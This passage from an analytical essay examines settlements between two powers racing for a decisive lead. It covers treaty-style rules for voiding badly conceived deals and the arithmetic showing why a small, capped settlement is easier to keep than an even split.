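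Forethought proposes letting an agreed future AI model void a deal that was badly conceived given what the parties could have known when they made it. This standard suits the problem because it excludes later news about who is ahead, but it is hard to tell a real mistake from regret. International law has a related rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving a treaty only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. Dynamic consistency likewise covers only foreseen contingencies. Negotiators could therefore list the outcomes they have considered, including a decisive lead for either side, so that neither could later claim not to have foreseen them.

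A settlement can also cover only part of the resources. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests a limit of perhaps 10% on the future resources that anyone may stake. The same limit applied to the two powers would guarantee each side 500 units and leave 9,000 to the race, so the winner would have 9,500 and the loser 500. At even odds, each side values this as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 5,000 for an even split and 100 for no deal. On the logarithmic scale, the small settlement provides almost four-fifths of the gain from the even split.

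It is also much easier to keep. A side certain to win would stay if leaving cost it just over 5% of its resources, rather than half. Without any penalty, a side prefers to stay until its chance of winning passes about 0.992, compared with 0.925 for the even split. After two favourable tests, even the most optimistic prior in the range gives a 0.974 chance of winning, so the side stays under every rule that starts from those priors. However, the race and its dangers continue, and the loser must still rely on a dominant winner to leave it 500 units.
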